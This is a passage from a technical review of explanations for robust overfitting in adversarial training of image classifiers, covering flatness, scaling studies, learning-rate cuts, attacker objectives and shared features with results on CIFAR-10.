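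*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a strong link between flat minima and good robust generalization, but most flatness measures in the larger study had little relation to the gap. Among networks that fitted well and trained without early stopping, the flatter ones even had larger gaps. Part of the disagreement may come from whether flatness is compared with robust test accuracy or with the gap. One measure from the 2021 paper, based on random changes to the weights, correlated more strongly with robust test accuracy than with the gap ($\tau$ of $-0.42$ against $-0.36$). Flatness could therefore help a training method reach higher robust accuracy without predicting how large its gap will be.

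Among networks with a similar loss under attack, the length of the input gradient was the best predictor of the gap, with a $\tau$ of $-0.35$. Networks whose outputs changed less around their training images tended to have larger gaps. Li and Li's composite classifier would show this pattern, because it is flat around its training inputs and steep around new ones. The result is evidence against treating smoothness at the training points as a sign of good generalization. It does not refute the law of robustness, which concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

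Kim and colleagues then checked over 100 published networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The correlations for margins and input gradients held on all three data sets.

### More data and larger networks

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of different quality. For perfect synthetic images, one of their formulas for the test loss reduces to

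$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{P^{a}} + \frac{B}{n^{b}} + E,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of examples and the other constants are fitted. With good images, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make the network about 3.0 times as large and the data set about 3.3 times as large.

These networks almost never saw the same image twice, so they had little chance to memorize images through repetition. They could still overfit to the peculiarities of synthetic images, and this happened sooner when the images were of lower quality. The experiments show that more data improves robust accuracy, but they do not measure how much the fall shrinks when a network makes many passes over a larger data set. The evidence that more data reduces the fall is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduces the gap.

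Bounds that do not shrink with more data have trouble explaining these results. Bartoldson and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images and a learning rate of 0.3 for data sets of 10 million, and batches of 2,048 and a rate of 0.2 for data sets of 100 million. One pass takes about 9,800 steps on the smaller set and 48,800 on the larger. If the schedules have the same shape, the summed step size is 3.3 times as large for the larger set, and so is the $\eta$ term in Xiao and colleagues' convex bound. But the fitted test loss falls as the data set grows. This does not make the upper bound false, but the bound cannot explain why more data helps. The result also counts against the prediction that robust test error would grow with training time even with unlimited data.

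Network size was not the main limit in these experiments either. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust test accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for an earlier network with 267 million. The smaller network did better because it trained on more data. This does not refute the lower bound of Li and colleagues, which shows only that some distributions require exponentially large networks.

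A larger network can have a higher peak and still lose more robustness afterwards. Wang and colleagues trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and measured robust test accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training method | Network | Best (%) | Final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | PreActResNet-18 | 47.51 | 42.31 | 5.20 |
| Plain adversarial | WideResNet-34-10 | 51.94 | 45.87 | 6.07 |
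| TRADES | PreActResNet-18 | 48.09 | 46.40 | 1.69 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.76 | 45.62 | 7.14 |

With TRADES, the larger network finished below the smaller one. But Rice and colleagues found a slightly smaller fall after doubling the width of a Wide ResNet, so size has no consistent effect on the fall. This counts against any theory in which extra parameters either cause robust overfitting or eliminate it.

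Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It was still first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in a 2026 listing, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls MeanSparse the most robust. However, RobustBench lists an attack that lowers MeanSparse to 73.10%. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's survey average only 53.44%.

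*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a model that uses randomness and no adversarial training. That figure comes from a version of AutoAttack for randomized defences, so it is not directly comparable.

The fitted formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much data and computation are available. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. To find out what causes this limit, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. The team judged, from the three people's answers and GPT-4's, that 727 of these 2,629 images no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class.

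Some perturbations at the usual radius therefore change what the picture shows, so they are not consistent. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, but this does not guarantee that every perturbation within $\varepsilon$ of an image preserves its class. The size theorem of Li and colleagues and the composite classifier of Li and Li both assume such a separation for all possible inputs. Part of the robust error on CIFAR-10 probably occurs simply because the benchmark's label is no longer right for the perturbed image.

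### The learning-rate cut

Wang and colleagues view adversarial training as a contest between the attacker and the training algorithm. At a high learning rate the two are in balance, and robust accuracy stays roughly constant on training and test images. After the rate drops, the network can fit finer details, so it learns to resist attacks on its training images by memorizing them.

Suppose an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a training photograph of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the cut, the network learns to label this attacked image "cat", so it associates those patterns with cats. An attacker can then strengthen the same patterns in a new photograph of a dog, and the network will label it "cat". Before the cut, the attacker would have had to add patterns from another class.

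Several experiments support this explanation. Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. From epoch 150 onwards, the network classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not been cut, but most of them correctly if it had.

They also tested the exchange of classes. The more often the network mistook cats for dogs on training images before the cut, the more often it should start mistaking dogs for cats on test images afterwards. Across pairs of classes, this correlation rose steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one. It is good evidence because the other theories do not predict it. In Li and Li's patch model, for example, the memorized noise is unrelated to any class.

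The timing of the fall in robust test accuracy is harder for the mathematical theories to explain. In these runs, accuracy began to fall as soon as the learning rate was cut, at whichever epoch that happened, and did not fall if the rate stayed constant. Larger cuts produced larger falls.

Over 200 epochs, the step sizes add up to nearly twice as much with a constant learning rate as with the usual schedule of two cuts. Xiao and colleagues' convex bound is therefore larger for the constant-rate run, which did not overfit. Fu and Wang's formula and the patch models have the same problem. In them, progress depends on the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so the constant-rate run should have moved further towards the harmful final state.

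A likely reason for the mismatch is that these models leave out the noise from random batches. At a high learning rate, this noise may keep the network from fitting the hardest examples. A theory that tracks the spread of the parameters, as Xu and Zhang's does, could include this effect.

However, robust accuracy can fall without a cut in the learning rate. It fell in Xiao and colleagues' runs at a constant rate of 0.01, and Rice and colleagues saw the fall begin before any cut on SVHN. A low rate therefore seems to matter more than a sudden change. Wang and colleagues allow for this, noting that gentler schedules only delay the fall, because the network eventually becomes able to fit the attacks.

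They also varied the attack strength. The fall grew with the training radius up to about $10/255$ and then shrank. They attribute this to weak attacks adding few harmful patterns and very strong ones being too hard to memorize. This result counts against theories in which a network always fits its training set and the damage increases with $\varepsilon$. It is compatible with linear classification, because large unrestricted perturbations acted as regularization in the experiments of Donhauser and colleagues.

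The proposed remedy, ReBAT, uses a smaller cut in the learning rate and a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to those of a copy whose weights are a running average of its own. With PreActResNet-18, robust test accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.13% at the best epoch and 51.22% at the end. Adversarial training can therefore avoid the fall in robust accuracy after the best epoch, but this result doesn't isolate the cause, since weight averaging and softer targets would also reduce overfitting if other explanations were right.

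### The attacker's loss

Robey and colleagues start from a mismatch between what the attacker maximizes and what it is supposed to achieve. The usual attack raises the classification loss, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two predictions:

| Prediction | True class | Strongest rival | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
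| A | 0.109 | 0.099 | 2.22 | correct |
| B | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker that maximizes the loss picks A and misses the error. Training on such perturbations need not reduce robust error.

Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives. For every wrong class $j$, the attacker searches for the perturbation that maximizes

$$f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y,$$

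the score of class $j$ minus the score of the true class. It then uses the perturbation with the largest difference. If the search is exact and this difference is positive, the attack has caused an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation can. The network still minimizes the usual loss at the chosen perturbation, because an upper limit on the number of errors is a sensible thing to minimize. The game is no longer zero-sum, since the attacker is not maximizing what the network minimizes.

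On CIFAR-10, they compared an 18-layer network trained this way with one trained with ordinary PGD, using ten attack steps for both. The figures are robust test accuracy in percent.

| Test attack | PGD training, best | PGD training, last | New training, best | New training, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74 | 39.90 | 45.67 | 45.39 |
| Their own attack, 10 steps | 43.64 | 40.21 | 44.54 | 44.36 |
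| APGD | 44.36 | 42.62 | 44.32 | 44.12 |

The new method almost removes the fall under all three attacks. Without it, the fall is 6.8 points under PGD but only 1.7 under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, yet the last PGD-trained network did better against it than against ten-step PGD, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting occurs because the usual loss is the wrong one, but other experiments show that this loss is not sufficient to cause it. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, networks trained with the usual loss did not overfit while the learning rate stayed high, and ReBAT prevented overfitting even though its attacker still maximized that loss.

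The mismatch does not seem to be necessary for overfitting either. With only two classes, the usual loss falls whenever the margin rises, so both attacks have the same optimal perturbation and there is no mismatch. Yet when Tsilivis and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network to tell the digit 2 from the digit 7, its robust test accuracy declined late in training. Donhauser and colleagues' linear classifier also has two classes and overfits. The new attack may still reduce overfitting with ten classes, perhaps because its perturbations are harder to memorize. Testing this would require comparing networks with the same robust training accuracy.

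### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose that adversarial training first learns both class-specific features and features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Detecting wheels lets a network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but it also raises the score of the wrong vehicle. Once the loss is low, they argue, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on shared features, which makes it less robust on new images.

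They measured the use of shared features on attacked test images. For each class, they calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to that class's score. They then compared these profiles for every pair of classes and summed the positive similarities. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this sum was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best epoch and 9.0 at the end of training.

The sum and the fall in robust accuracy also changed together across training radii:

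| Training radius | Shared-feature score, best | Shared-feature score, last | Fall in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

At larger radii, the network learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to lose. But the score alone does not determine robustness. At $8/255$, the final network had a much lower score than the network at epoch 10 but higher robust accuracy (42.5% against 36.9%).

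Wei and colleagues support the idea with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Every feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model puts weight $w_1$ on the class-specific features and $w_2$ on the shared ones. The training loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true class's score, averaged over the distribution, plus a penalty $\frac\lambda2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$.

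An attack lowers the margin over either rival by $2\varepsilon(w_1 + w_2)$. The same class-specific feature separates the true class from both rivals, but a different shared feature separates it from each. The loss counts only the closer rival, so it depends on the smaller of two shared features, whose mean is $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt\pi$. Minimizing the loss gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\max\{0,\ \mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi} - 2\varepsilon\}}{\lambda}.$$

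With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the shared features lose all their weight at $\varepsilon \approx 0.36$, while the class-specific features keep some until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. Wei and colleagues prove that increasing $w_2$, up to $w_1$, would make correct classification under attack more likely.

The model shows that minimizing a worst-case loss can discard useful shared features, but overfitting cannot occur in it. Its loss is an average over all possible examples, so training data and new data do not differ, and more data would not help. The harm arises because the loss does not match the robust error, which is closer to the argument of Robey and colleagues than to memorization. The only evidence linking the discarded features to the fall during training is therefore the measurements, which are correlations.

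### Explanations that the experiments do not separate

The explanations based on the learning rate, the loss of shared features and Lee and Chung's unlearnable examples all describe a similar sequence. The network first learns patterns that carry over to new images, then fits attacked training images it had been getting wrong, which weakens what it had learned. The three could describe one process, in which the low learning rate lets the network fit the unlearnable images, and fitting them makes it lose the shared features.

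The success of remedies does little to show which theory is right. Early stopping, weight averaging and softer labels all make a network fit its hardest training images less closely. The stabilized algorithms built to suppress kinks also do this, and their gains hardly depended on the smoothing. If a remedy works by loosening the fit, its success supports every theory in which a close fit is harmful.

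Lee and Chung's experiment is more informative, because shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images hardly changed the course of robust test accuracy. A cat with added dog patterns might then be labelled "ship", so the network would no longer learn to connect dog patterns with cats in particular. The fall in robust test accuracy therefore probably does not require the exact exchange of classes that Wang and colleagues observed, although learning to connect the pattern with any wrong class could have the same effect.

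A direct test would remove the unlearnable images and keep the usual learning-rate cuts. If these images cause the fall, most of it should disappear. If the fall remains, the low learning rate must also do harm through images the network can learn from.
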